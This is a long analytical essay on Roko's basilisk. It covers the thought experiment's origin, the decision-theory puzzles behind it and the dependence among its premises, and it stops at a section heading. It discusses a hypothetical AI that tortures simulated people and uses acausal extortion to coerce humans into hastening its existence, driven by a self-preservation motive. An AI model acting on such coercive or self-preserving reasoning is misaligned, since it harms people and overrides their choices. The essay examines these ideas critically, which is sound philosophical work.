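# Roko's basilisk: how its premises depend on one another, and whether anyone should act on such an argument

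## What Roko's basilisk is and where it came from

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did too little to help. A user named Roko posted it on 23 July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. The argument draws on decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Unlike an ordinary threat, this one has nobody to deliver it, because the AI does not exist yet. The people it would punish may be dead by the time it does. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject for several years, so most people know the argument from second-hand versions that differ from the original.

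### The post of July 2010

Roko called his post "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Some readers of LessWrong believed that reducing existential risk (the risk of events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future) mattered more than any other cause, and the "burden" was their struggle over how much of their money to give to it. The charity they had in mind was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Roko was an intern there at the time, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a long and unfriendly history of the affair.

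Roko added a stranger worry to this one about money. Suppose the arrival of superhuman AI goes well, and a benevolent superintelligent AI ends up in charge of the world as a "singleton", a single decision-maker that no rival can overrule. Roko wrote that this AI might have committed itself to punishing everyone who had known about existential risk and had given less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing it. People who had never heard of the problem would enjoy "a world of fun and plenty", but the same world would be a living hell for a large fraction of the donors, perhaps the less generous half. Roko granted that this would be unjust, but thought a utilitarian might accept that kind of injustice.

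A benevolent AI might punish people who held back donations because the threat of punishment could save lives. More than 150,000 people die every day, and an AI able to save them would have reason to want to exist sooner. If potential donors expected punishment for holding back, they would give more, making the good outcome more likely or bringing it about earlier. Anyone who gave more out of fear would only confirm that the threat worked on them. The threat doesn't apply to people who don't know about it, because it can't influence them. Roko also thought the punishment would be harshest for people who had considered this argument, since they would be better able to model the AI's reasoning.

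The AI in the post came from a specific proposal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligence should carry out humanity's wishes as they would be "if we knew more, thought faster", and were closer to the people we would like to be. In his example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, even though he has decided on box A, and that a helper who knows where the diamond is should attend to the volition. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same idea to everyone at once. The AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough, and it needs more agreement to steer the world toward a particular future than to prevent something. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry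 in an online reference work on AI alignment, restricts the proposal to a very advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can aim it at a complicated goal.

So the threat in Roko's post comes from the AI that humanity gets if its builders succeed. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that no AI built on CEV would behave this way, because torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values. The 2004 proposal seems to support him, because a programme of torturing donors is very specific and so would need a very broad consensus among people's extrapolated wishes.

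Roko meant the scenario as an objection to CEV. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) quotes the best evidence for this, an exchange in the comments under Roko's post. A commenter remarked that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute's gates than to bring it more money. Roko answered, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that could not use negative incentives against people working to reduce existential risk. Bensinger points out that later writers confused a conditional with an argument for its consequence. From "if we build this AI, it will punish people who hold back", one person may conclude that he should stop holding back, while another may conclude, as Roko did, that nobody should build the AI. RationalWiki introduces the basilisk as an argument,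 similar to Pascal's wager, for funding such projects, but it also acknowledges that Roko was partly trying to expose a flaw in CEV.

Roko suggested that donors who already felt threatened buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to giving any winnings to AI research. His suggestion relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. In some branch, a version of the buyer would win and donate the money, and Roko supposed that this would count as keeping the buyer's side of the bargain.

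Roko's post got its name later. A LessWrong user, jimrandomh, compared the idea to "BLIT", a 1988 short story by David Langford about images that crash the mind and kill anyone who looks at them. Langford called such an image a "basilisk", after the legendary reptile with a lethal glance. For some months people on the site spoke of "the Forbidden Post"; RationalWiki traces "Roko's basilisk" to a user called cousin_it in early 2011. On LessWrong, a basilisk came to mean any information that endangers the people who hear it. The more general term is "information hazard", which means true or possibly true information that can cause harm by being known. The label suits Roko's post because, if the argument worked, reading it would put the reader at risk.

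### Two puzzles from decision theory

Punishing someone in the future cannot cause a donation in the past. Roko addressed this problem with ideas that grew out of a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already studied the agent, filled the boxes and left. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this when choosing.

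The second puzzle is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Two players who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give it payoffs that match Newcomb's problem cell for cell:

| The agent's choice | Predictor expected one box, or copy cooperates | Predictor expected two boxes, or copy defects |
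|---|---|---|
| Take box B only, or cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes, or defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects. The prediction has already been made and her copy is in another room, so nothing she does now can affect which column she is in. In either column, the lower row pays $1,000 more, so she takes both boxes and defects against her copy. The predictor can foresee this, so she usually finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000. The copies also leave with $1,000 each, when they could each have had a million.

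With a 99% accurate predictor, people who take only box B average $990,000 and people who take both boxes average $11,000. If the predictor is equally accurate about both groups, those who take only box B average more as long as her accuracy is above 50.05%.

Causal decision theorists do not accept these figures as a refutation. Their usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that the problem rewards irrationality, since taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever box B contains. They can grant that a rational person would train herself in advance to take only box B, because the training would cause the predictor to fill it. They still consider taking one box a mistake once the boxes are set.

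Logical decision theories, a newer family of proposals, reject this verdict. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives their common rule as "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm." The agent regards her choice as the result of a procedure and asks what would follow if that procedure gave a different result wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both return 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, with no signal passing between them, and it makes no sense to imagine one of them giving a different correct answer. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. An agent who reasons this way treats the two cells of the table where her choice and the prediction disagree as possible only if the predictor errs. She therefore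 compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, and takes one. The same reasoning leads her to cooperate with her copy.

The theories in this family carry this out in different ways. Timeless decision theory, the version by Yudkowsky that Roko had in mind, adds a node for the output of the agent's procedure to an ordinary causal diagram and works out what changes when that node changes. Updateless decision theory, by the cryptographer Wei Dai, has the agent choose a policy, which is a plan for what to do given each possible observation. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, also selects policies and states its rule as an expected-utility formula. Arbital's introduction to these theories gives no general algorithm for working out what would be the case if a procedure gave an output that it does not in fact give, because none exists. In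 July 2010 the theory was even less developed, and Yudkowsky wrote in his reply to Roko of waiting for a better worked-out version.

These theories treat only some correlations as a kind of influence. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an imaginary lesion that causes people both to enjoy smoking and to develop cancer. In this case, smoking is evidence of having the lesion, but refraining would not help, because the lesion contains no model of the smoker's reasoning and would be there anyway. Their agent therefore smokes here, but takes one box in Newcomb's problem. So Roko's argument requires more than a loose resemblance between a donor and a future AI. One would have to be predicting the other, or the two would have to reason in nearly the same way.

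### From boxes to threats

If two agents can predict each other well enough, they can cooperate as the copies do, even when they live centuries apart. LessWrong users call this acausal trade, a mutually beneficial exchange between agents who cannot communicate and instead act on predictions of each other. Roko noticed that the same reasoning seems to allow extortion.

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Roko's basilisk* explains the idea with two characters: Alice, who is alive now, and Bob, a program that will run later. Bob's code produces things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. Alice has a copy of the code and is certain that Bob will someday run, so she knows what will happen if she leaves him no money, even though he has sent her nothing and does not yet exist.

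Whether Alice should worry depends on how Bob makes decisions. If he follows CDT, the threat fails. By the time he runs, Alice has either left the money or not, so punishing her would take resources and gain him nothing, and Alice can see in his code that he won't do it. Nor can he bind himself in advance, as the one-boxer in training could, because Alice decides before he exists. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he can reason that Alice's prediction of him depends on what his procedure outputs, as the predictor's did in Newcomb's problem. A procedure that outputs "punish" might then get him the money. This is an acausal threat, which is meant to work without any signal between the parties because each predicts the other.

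In the example, Alice has Bob's exact code and is certain that he will exist. Nobody reading LessWrong in 2010 had the code of any future AI or certainty that it would exist.

### Roko's version and the common one

Most people know a different basilisk from the one Roko described. In The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, the AI is self-aware and all-powerful, helping to create it guarantees human obsolescence, and failing to help may mean eternal punishment. This version leaves out the AI's benevolence. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), a hostile blog post, reproduces a passage from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You* in which the AI threatens to torture a perfect copy of the reader's mind for billions of subjective years unless the reader works to create it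 as fast as possible. Even LessWrong's entry opens with a "sufficiently powerful AI agent" that would torture anyone who imagined it and did not work to create it, and mentions CEV and the donors only later.

In the common version, the AI may be any AI that wants to exist, which changes both its motive and how people could avoid the danger. Roko's AI has a motive that is easy to understand, because lives are lost while its creation is delayed. If an AI merely wants to have existed sooner, that desire needs some other explanation. Roko recommended avoiding the danger by declining to build the one proposed design that posed it. Declining looks much harder if the danger could come from any powerful AI that anyone might build, and obeying begins to look prudent. The common version gave the basilisk its reputation as an argument for serving the AI, though Bensinger found that the writers who described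 it that way never cited anyone who had used Roko's argument for that purpose.

However, the broader version is not just a journalists' mistake. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had seen the part about CEV as a red herring and had immediately generalised the idea to a class of similar scenarios. He thought Roko's original was obviously wrong, but he worried that some variant might work.

Both versions supposedly give people living now a reason to make a sacrifice, whether by giving away their income, working to hasten an AI, or campaigning against one. What would have to be true for either version to be a reason to act?

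## The argument written out premise by premise

Roko never numbered his premises, so the list below is one possible reconstruction. The argument needs all nine of these premises to be true. They are worded to cover both Roko's benevolent AI and the AI of the common version.

- P1. A sufficiently powerful AI will exist one day.
- P2. This AI will want its own creation to have been likelier, or to have happened earlier.
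- P3. It can find out what a particular person in its past did, including whether she knew about it and held back.
- P4. Its punishment would fall on something that person has reason to care about. If she has died by then, this means a copy or simulation of her.
- P5. The AI reasons in a way that gives it a motive to punish after the fact, when her choice is long over.
- P6. Her choice really tracks what the AI would do. If the mere idea of punishment is enough to move her, the AI can bluff.
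- P7. She is someone whom such threats move.
- P8. No comparable agent would punish her for complying.
- P9. The harm she avoids is worth the cost of complying.

P1, P2 and P3 are empirical claims about what people will build, what goals it will have, and how much evidence of the past will survive. P4 and P9 are philosophical. P4 concerns personal identity, and P9 depends on how to weigh a small chance of something terrible against a sacrifice that is certain. P6, P7 and P8 are strategic claims about what the parties can predict about each other and how each would respond. P5 is partly philosophical and partly empirical. Whether punishing after the fact can ever make sense is a philosophical question, but what a given AI would do is an empirical one, because the AI could follow a mistaken decision theory.

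### Other ways of dividing it

*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a sceptical blog post, counts "at least four premises" that hardly anyone outside LessWrong would recognise, though it has described about five by the end. It counts only the exotic ideas, such as timeless decision theory and the belief that your clone is you. RationalWiki's article, as of March 2021, lists twelve conditions under the heading "Chained conditions are less probable", some indented beneath others.

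Most of the twelve conditions restate P1, P3, P4 and P5. They require that this particular AI have a non-negligible chance of existing, that it be able to deduce and simulate a close copy of the reader, that the copy's pain matter to the reader as her own would, and that the AI have no better use for its resources. The first condition on the list, that a human brain can meaningfully model a superintelligence, is part of P6, because someone whose picture of the AI is too crude cannot be responding to what it would actually do. P2, P7 and P8 are not on the list, although RationalWiki deals with P7 and P8 elsewhere in the article, in its advice to ignore acausal blackmail and its comparison with Pascal's wager.

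Some of the conditions are stronger than the argument needs. RationalWiki requires timeless decision theory to be so obviously true that any friendly superintelligence would adopt it at once, but P5 would also hold if the builders had programmed the theory in or the AI had adopted it by mistake. Another condition is that the theory must be a good guide to everyday decisions, but it only has to govern this one. One condition does add something to the argument, which is that an AI able to copy the reader must somehow be unable to copy the people it was "too late to save". If it could copy them too, their deaths would matter less, and so would the delay.

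RationalWiki concludes that more conditions mean a lower probability. That is true when each added condition might fail. But the number of conditions listed is a poor guide to the probability, because the same argument can be split into four, five, nine or twelve conditions. For example, RationalWiki lists separately that the AI has no better use for its resources and that it thinks the punishment is worth carrying out, which are nearly the same condition.

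By 2026, a revised version of the argument was circulating on LessWrong without benevolence or coherent extrapolated volition. *Are there any extremely strong arguments that acausal…*, a long thread on the subject, gives its premise as a future superintelligence that "wants to maximize the number of possible worlds in which it exists". This changes P2 by replacing Roko's motive of saving lives with the AI's self-interest.

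The revision also loosens P3. The AI might scan old internet records for people who had considered the threat and defied it, or it might simulate roughly average human minds having the same thoughts, or whole classes of similar minds, without identifying anybody. The thread's author suggests that most people who think about the basilisk could count as equivalent. Not having to identify individuals makes the AI's task much easier, but it weakens P4, because a person who would dread the torture of her exact copy has far less reason to feel threatened by the torture of an average mind thinking about the basilisk.

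Also by definition, no countervailing reason deters the revised AI from its policy of punishment. This makes P5 and some of P8 part of the AI's definition, but they still need support, because P1 must now be the claim that an AI with all of these traits will exist. The critics in the LessWrong thread mostly grant that some superintelligence is coming, but they could still reject this much stronger claim.

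### Four kinds of dependence

The premises depend on one another in at least four ways. Writers on the basilisk usually describe the premises as a chain or a stack, and this division does not come from their work.

Some premises presuppose others. P3 concerns what the AI can find out, so it presupposes that such an AI will exist. An AI of that power might be able to reconstruct a dead person's conduct, but this gives nobody a reason for fear if the AI never exists. P4 presupposes P3 when the person has died, because an AI with too little information to tell what she did also has too little to build a copy of her to punish. If she is still alive when the AI arrives, no copy is needed and P4 is close to trivial.

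One premise can also be evidence for another. A more powerful AI is more likely to be able to work out someone's conduct from old records, so learning that a very powerful AI is on the way should raise one's confidence in P3. It should also lower one's confidence in P6. A commenter in the thread points out that the AI does best by tricking people into expecting punishment and then not using resources to carry it out. The further the AI's abilities exceed a human's, the harder it is for the human to tell a real threat from a bluff.

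P5 and P6 both depend on a link between the AI's decision to punish and a choice someone made before the AI existed. P5 requires the AI to treat the two as linked, and P6 requires the link to be real. Like Bob in the earlier example, an AI that follows CDT has no motive to punish, so there is no real punishment for anyone's choice to track. Both premises then fail for the same reason, and a critic who has shown that one fails doesn't need a separate argument against the other.

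It is not enough for the AI to adopt a logical decision theory at some point. An AI that starts out with CDT has a reason to rewrite itself before it meets predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem, but it values the rewrite only for its future effects. According to the same LessWrong thread, it would therefore become an agent that takes part in acausal deals starting after the rewrite and ignores any that started before.

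*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the gap with a case in which the AI is the victim. In the "Retro Blackmail" problem, a researcher has stolen the original source code of a wealthy AI system. He will decide whether to release a virus by using the stolen code to predict whether the system would give in to his demands. The system can modify itself after the theft but before he decides. To see why it should commit to refusing, it has to recognise that the stolen version would reach the same conclusion when facing the same question. CDT doesn't account for this connection because it treats the theft as a past event that the system can no longer affect.

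A threat against people alive today is also a deal that starts in the AI's past. The basilisk therefore needs an AI that acquired its logical decision theory other than through causal self-interest. The thread's author thinks the AI might have learned to reason this way before it became superintelligent, in which case it would have no reason to switch back.

P5 and P6 both depend on logical decision theory, so an argument that does without it has to replace both. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, another LessWrong post, attempts this by supposing that the reader may already be inside the simulation, so that no AI has to influence the past. Suppose you ask yourself whether to do everything you can to bring about a simulated observer who is asking this same question, and who will suffer horribly if they answer no. If you answer no, you may turn out to be that observer, created by somebody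 who answered yes.

The post supports this with anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one is a certain sort of observer. Suppose one person in 10,000 ever asks the question in the ordinary world, while nearly everyone does in a world full of these simulations. Finding yourself asking it then favours the simulated world by a factor of about 10,000. But this factor only adjusts the odds you started with, so if the simulated world started out a billion times less likely than the ordinary one, it would still be about 100,000 times less likely. The post concedes that any other hypothesis that fills the universe with minds having your present thoughts gets the same boost. Its author later doubted the whole step, because exactly one observer is you on either hypothesis, so your asking the question may be no evidence at all.

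The post attributes this argument to Roko, but RationalWiki traces it to a February 2010 post by Stuart Armstrong and notes that Roko did not use it. It is better treated as a separate argument for a similar demand. Objections to P5 and P6 do not apply to it, but it needs its own premise that such simulations are common. The post that credits Roko gives no independent reason to believe this premise.

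The last kind of dependence is a loop between the AI's motive and the person's compliance. The AI has a reason to punish refusal only if the prospect of punishment would get people to comply, and people have a reason to comply only if the AI would punish refusal. Punishment and compliance each make sense given the other, but so do refusal and no punishment. So one cannot establish P5 first and then move on to P7, and showing that each would be reasonable if the other were true supports neither. Which of the two stable outcomes to expect depends on how a rational person responds to threats.

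### Would the AI want to have been created sooner?

In Roko's version, P2 is easy to believe because the AI is concerned for lives, but that concern also makes it unlikely to torture anyone, which weakens P5.

In a passage that RationalWiki quotes, Yudkowsky put the probability of a friendly AI doing this at "~0", and added that if he ever expected some design to behave that way, he would build a different AI. Strictly speaking, this doesn't refute P2, because a kind AI may regret every day of delay and still refuse to torture anyone over it.

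Owlmirror, a commenter under *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, says that a project whose AI tortures people to manipulate them has failed to make a friendly one. That is a fair use of the word, but it risks settling the point by definition, and projects do fail. Yudkowsky's second remark covers the failures that builders foresee. It doesn't cover an AI that its builders got wrong without noticing, close enough to human values to mourn the people who died waiting for it but far enough from them to torture others for the delay. A crude utilitarian AI, one that adds up welfare and respects no other limits, would fit this description. The benevolent version is therefore coherent, but it depends on one particular near miss, and most ways of getting an AI's values wrong would not produce it.

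Owlmirror also argues that RationalWiki's condition about lives "too late to save" creates a dilemma. If the AI can simulate the dead accurately, it can bring back everyone who died before it arrived, so no lives were lost to the delay and there is nothing to punish. If it cannot, it would be torturing a stranger who shares the donor's name. Owlmirror soon noticed that the argument has a gap, because the AI might be able to make accurate copies only of people who were alive when it arrived or whose brains had been frozen.

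The dilemma has other gaps. A donor who spent years writing on the internet has left far more material for a reconstruction than most people who die on a given day, so the AI might be able to copy her but not them. Copying the dead also doesn't undo the hunger and war they lived through in the meantime. The dilemma still weakens the benevolent motive, most of all for readers who accept P4. If a copy of you is you, then a copy of a dead person is that person, and the AI can save them after their death.

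The revised version escapes both objections because its AI is not kind. The AI wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can, which the thread's author calls "a predictable preference for an AI to have". The usual reasoning is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in existence, since it can do nothing for its goal once it is gone. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, an essay about norms that agents might share without communicating, goes further, arguing that self-preservation "implies existence in the first place", so it may be best to help powerful beings come into existence.

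The step is less natural than it sounds, because an AI that wants to survive can act on that wish, whereas its creation has already happened. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz devised a case that shows what it would take to act on a wish to have been created. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He values existing, even miserably, and has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, his father would probably have followed that advice and the man would not exist, so the theory tells him to have children.

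Schwarz intends this as an objection to the theory, since the man already exists and would gain only misery. The LessWrong post *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* addresses the complaint that the case is unfair. It argues that if someone rigs the world to reward rational people less, being rational will sometimes leave people worse off.

Whoever is right about the man, the revised basilisk is in his position, because it already exists. If it follows CDT, it may wish that its creation had been more likely, as someone may wish she had been born in a richer country, without acting on the wish. To spend resources on making its creation more likely, it must either care about what happens in other possible worlds or choose its policy as though it did not yet know that it exists. Some AIs might care about other worlds and others might not. Updateless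 decision theory recommends choosing a policy in the second way, so P2 has the same basis as P5 and P6. The man also has an advantage over the AI, because he and his father run the same procedure on the same question, while nobody deciding whether to give money to AI research is running the AI's procedure.

The commenter who recommended helping powerful beings into existence also asked, "but which ones?" If nearly every powerful AI would want its own existence to have been made more likely, P8 has a problem, because, as a participant in the LessWrong thread observes, making one AI more likely makes another less likely. If only a few designs would have this preference, Yudkowsky's reply applies again, and the builders can choose a different design. Another participant adds that people would first have to agree to build only AIs that practise extortion, which would be a strange agreement. The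 thread's author answers that nobody would need to choose the policy, because any superintelligence would arrive at it. Much of their disagreement is over how common the preference would be, but the argument has a problem whether it is common or rare.

The AI's wish also gives it no reason to threaten people who could not have helped. The novelist Charles Stross, whom RationalWiki cites, objects that if the AI develops from a simpler "seed" program that repeatedly improves itself, people alive now will have contributed only very indirectly to its existence. He compares punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for her lack of foresight. His comparison is about blame, but a threat requires only that the people threatened can influence the outcome. The thread's author thinks that an AI with a universe to gain would care about tiny differences in its chances. If so, any AI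 that stood to lose by the same tiny difference would also care.

An AI might well prefer to have existed sooner, as P2 says, but it is therefore doubtful that this preference would motivate it to torture anyone. In the benevolent version, the AI's kindness would weigh against torture. In the revised version, the AI would need either an unusual desire to torture or the same decision theory that P5 needs.

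### What falls with what

The table shows which premises fail or no longer matter if a given premise is false for one particular person. It does not apply to the variant in which the reader may already be in a simulation. P5, the AI's motive, fails directly or indirectly if any other premise fails. This is why objections on subjects as different as personal identity and whether threats influence people often lead to the same conclusion, that the AI has no reason to punish.

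| If this is false | These fall too | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| P1, a powerful AI will exist | P2 to P6, P9 | There is no AI to want, know or punish anything. P8 becomes trivially true if no comparable agent exists either. |
| P2, it wants to have been likelier or earlier | P5, P6, P9 | Punishment would serve no wish that the AI has. |
| P3, it can find out what she did | P5, P6, P9, and P4 if she has died | The AI cannot make punishment depend on conduct it cannot discover. |
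| P4, the punishment falls on something she has reason to care about | P5, P6, P7, P9 | The threat gives her no reason to comply, so the AI gains nothing by it. |
| P5, it has a motive to punish after the fact | P6, P9 | There is no real punishment for her choice to track. |
| P6, her choice tracks what it would do | P5, P9 | The AI can bluff and save the expense. |
| P7, such threats move her | P5, P6, P9 | She refuses whatever the AI would do. |
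| P8, no comparable agent punishes compliance | P9, and then P7, P5 and P6 if the rival's threat leads her to refuse | Complying exchanges one punishment for another. |
| P9, the harm avoided is worth the cost | None directly, but P7, P5 and P6 if she acts on it | Someone who thinks the price too high refuses, and her refusal removes the AI's motive. |

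## How to estimate the probability of a chain of dependent premises

Because so many of the premises fail together, nobody can find the probability of the whole argument by judging each premise on its own and multiplying the results. The method that does work is the chain rule. For three claims A, B and C, it is:

Pr(A and B and C) = Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) × Pr(C given A and B)

The conditional probability Pr(B given A) is the probability of B assuming A is true. In a longer chain, each factor is conditional on all the earlier premises, so the factor for P6 is the probability of P6 assuming P1 to P5 are true.

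Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a sufficiently powerful AI will ever exist (P1), and a 40% chance that such an AI, if it existed, could find out what she did (P3). The probability of both is 50% × 40%, or 20%. This is also the probability that such an AI will ever be able to find out what she did, because the 20% already accounts for the chance that there will be no AI. If she multiplies the 20% by the 50% for P1, she gets 10%, which is too low because she has counted the possibility of no AI twice.

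This mistake causes the largest error with P5, the premise about the AI's motive. P5 fails if almost any other premise fails, so if someone estimates its probability without assuming the others are true, that estimate already reflects nearly all their doubts about the argument. If they then multiply it by the probabilities of the other premises, they count those doubts twice.

One can estimate the premises in any order, because Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) equals Pr(B) × Pr(A given B). This helps with punishment and compliance, which depend on each other. One can estimate the probability of either first, and then the probability of the other assuming the first holds.

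### Why added detail persuades

Every factor in the chain rule is at most 1, so adding a claim can never make the whole more probable. People often judge otherwise. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 undergraduates about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The psychologists asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent of the students chose the feminist bank teller.

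That answer is wrong whatever Linda is like, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* explains this with the chain rule, by which the probability that Linda is both equals the probability that she is a bank teller times the probability that she is a feminist given that she is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this kind of error the conjunction fallacy. They think the students judged how well each description fitted Linda, and "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller".

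The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case they made no mistake. To check, Tversky and Kahneman had 119 other students rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives less reason to read the statements as alternatives, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. The error was less common when students had to say which statement they would bet on to win $10 (56%), and among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses (36%). Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, also found significantly fewer errors when they offered mild incentives. So the 85% depends partly on how Tversky and Kahneman asked the question.

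Their results on forecasting are more relevant to the basilisk. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that U.S.-Soviet relations would be suspended. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although both events cannot happen unless relations are suspended. Students made the same error about floods. They estimated a 2.2% probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood.

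Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. If Russia did invade Poland, a break in relations would be quite likely, and this higher probability pulls the estimate up. In terms of the chain rule, the forecasters gave too much weight to the probability of a break given an invasion and too little to the probability of the invasion itself.

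Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They told 115 students that a man, Mr. F., had been picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When a different group judged the probability that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr. G. was over 55, the error rate fell to 29%. The plausible connection between age and heart attacks seems to have caused about half of the errors.

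Roko's post connects the daily deaths to the AI's wish to exist sooner, and that wish to the threat. Each connection makes the torture easier to believe but also makes the claim more specific. An AI that tortures people from its past for some reason is at least as probable as one that does it for the reason Roko gives.

The conjunction rule doesn't support RationalWiki's further conclusion that the more convincing a story is, the less likely it is. The rule only compares a story with the same story plus an extra claim. When two stories are different, one may be more convincing because the evidence for it is better. An extra claim also barely lowers a story's probability if the earlier claims practically guarantee it.

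### The multiple-stage fallacy

People who know about the conjunction fallacy can make the opposite mistake, which Yudkowsky named in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. They split an event into many stages, give each a probability, and multiply the probabilities to get a small number.

His main example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *multiple stage fallacy*, Silver named six stages that Trump would have to pass, beginning with "Free-for-all" and ending with "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so at most a 1 in 64 chance, or about 1.6%, of passing all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. At 50% for each of the remaining two, his chance of winning would have been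 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver later wrote, "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

Yudkowsky thinks people who reason this way usually make three mistakes. First, they use unconditional probabilities where they need conditional ones. For example, a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so he should have better than even odds at the fifth. Yudkowsky adds that people who know this still tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their views much less than living through one. Second, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, so some of the stages they list are not necessary. Third, they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by listing more stages.

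If each of ten stages has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,000. It rises to about 35% if each stage has a 90% chance, and to about 90% if each has a 99% chance. A cautious person may think of both 90% and 99% as "almost certainly", but over ten stages they lead to quite different conclusions. Someone who gives every premise of the basilisk an even chance gets 1 in 16 from a list of four premises and about 1 in 4,000 from RationalWiki's list of twelve conditions.

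Trump's victory doesn't by itself show that Silver's method was bad, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky grants that a low estimate might have been reasonable in August. His complaint is about the two stages that remained in March. The market price implied probabilities of about 90% for one and 80% for the other, or 72% together, and few people would have dared to estimate them that high in advance. But if Silver had used those two figures in August and kept 50% for each of the first four stages, he would still have got only 4.5%. Most of his doubt came from the early stages, and the March prices don't show what probabilities he should have given those.

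Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death would one day be revived. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in the original had explained, and that he saw no other route to revival likely enough to matter. He also said he had no motive to list extra stages, because he had been ready to sign up for cryonics if the result exceeded a threshold he had set beforehand. He admitted that his first version had put too much probability on unnamed "other" failures, and that it is hard to imagine a run of surprising successes and then judge the next step.

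Kaufman still defends the method. Businesses routinely estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something by multiplying the rates at each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting tournament, used staged estimates all the time. But a business can count how many visitors pass each step, and tournament forecasters soon learn whether they were right. No one has observed the later steps of Roko's argument, so there are no observations to correct a bad estimate.

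Choosing middling probabilities can also distort an estimate in either direction. It made Trump's chances look too low because the right figures for the last stages were high. But if the right figure for a premise is one in a million, someone unwilling to go below 5% will overestimate it by a factor of 50,000. Some of the basilisk's premises may well be this improbable. If Yudkowsky's near-zero estimate for a friendly AI is right, 5% for P5 in Roko's version is far too high.

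Whether it is a mistake to leave out other routes depends on what a person wants to know. The chain rule gives the probability that all the listed premises are true. A person who wants to know how likely she is to suffer for not helping an AI needs to include the other ways it could happen, such as if she is already in a simulation. An AI could also meet P3 either by reading old records or by simulating minds like hers. If each method had a 30% chance of working and the two were independent, there would be a 51% chance that at least one worked.

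### Premises that share a root

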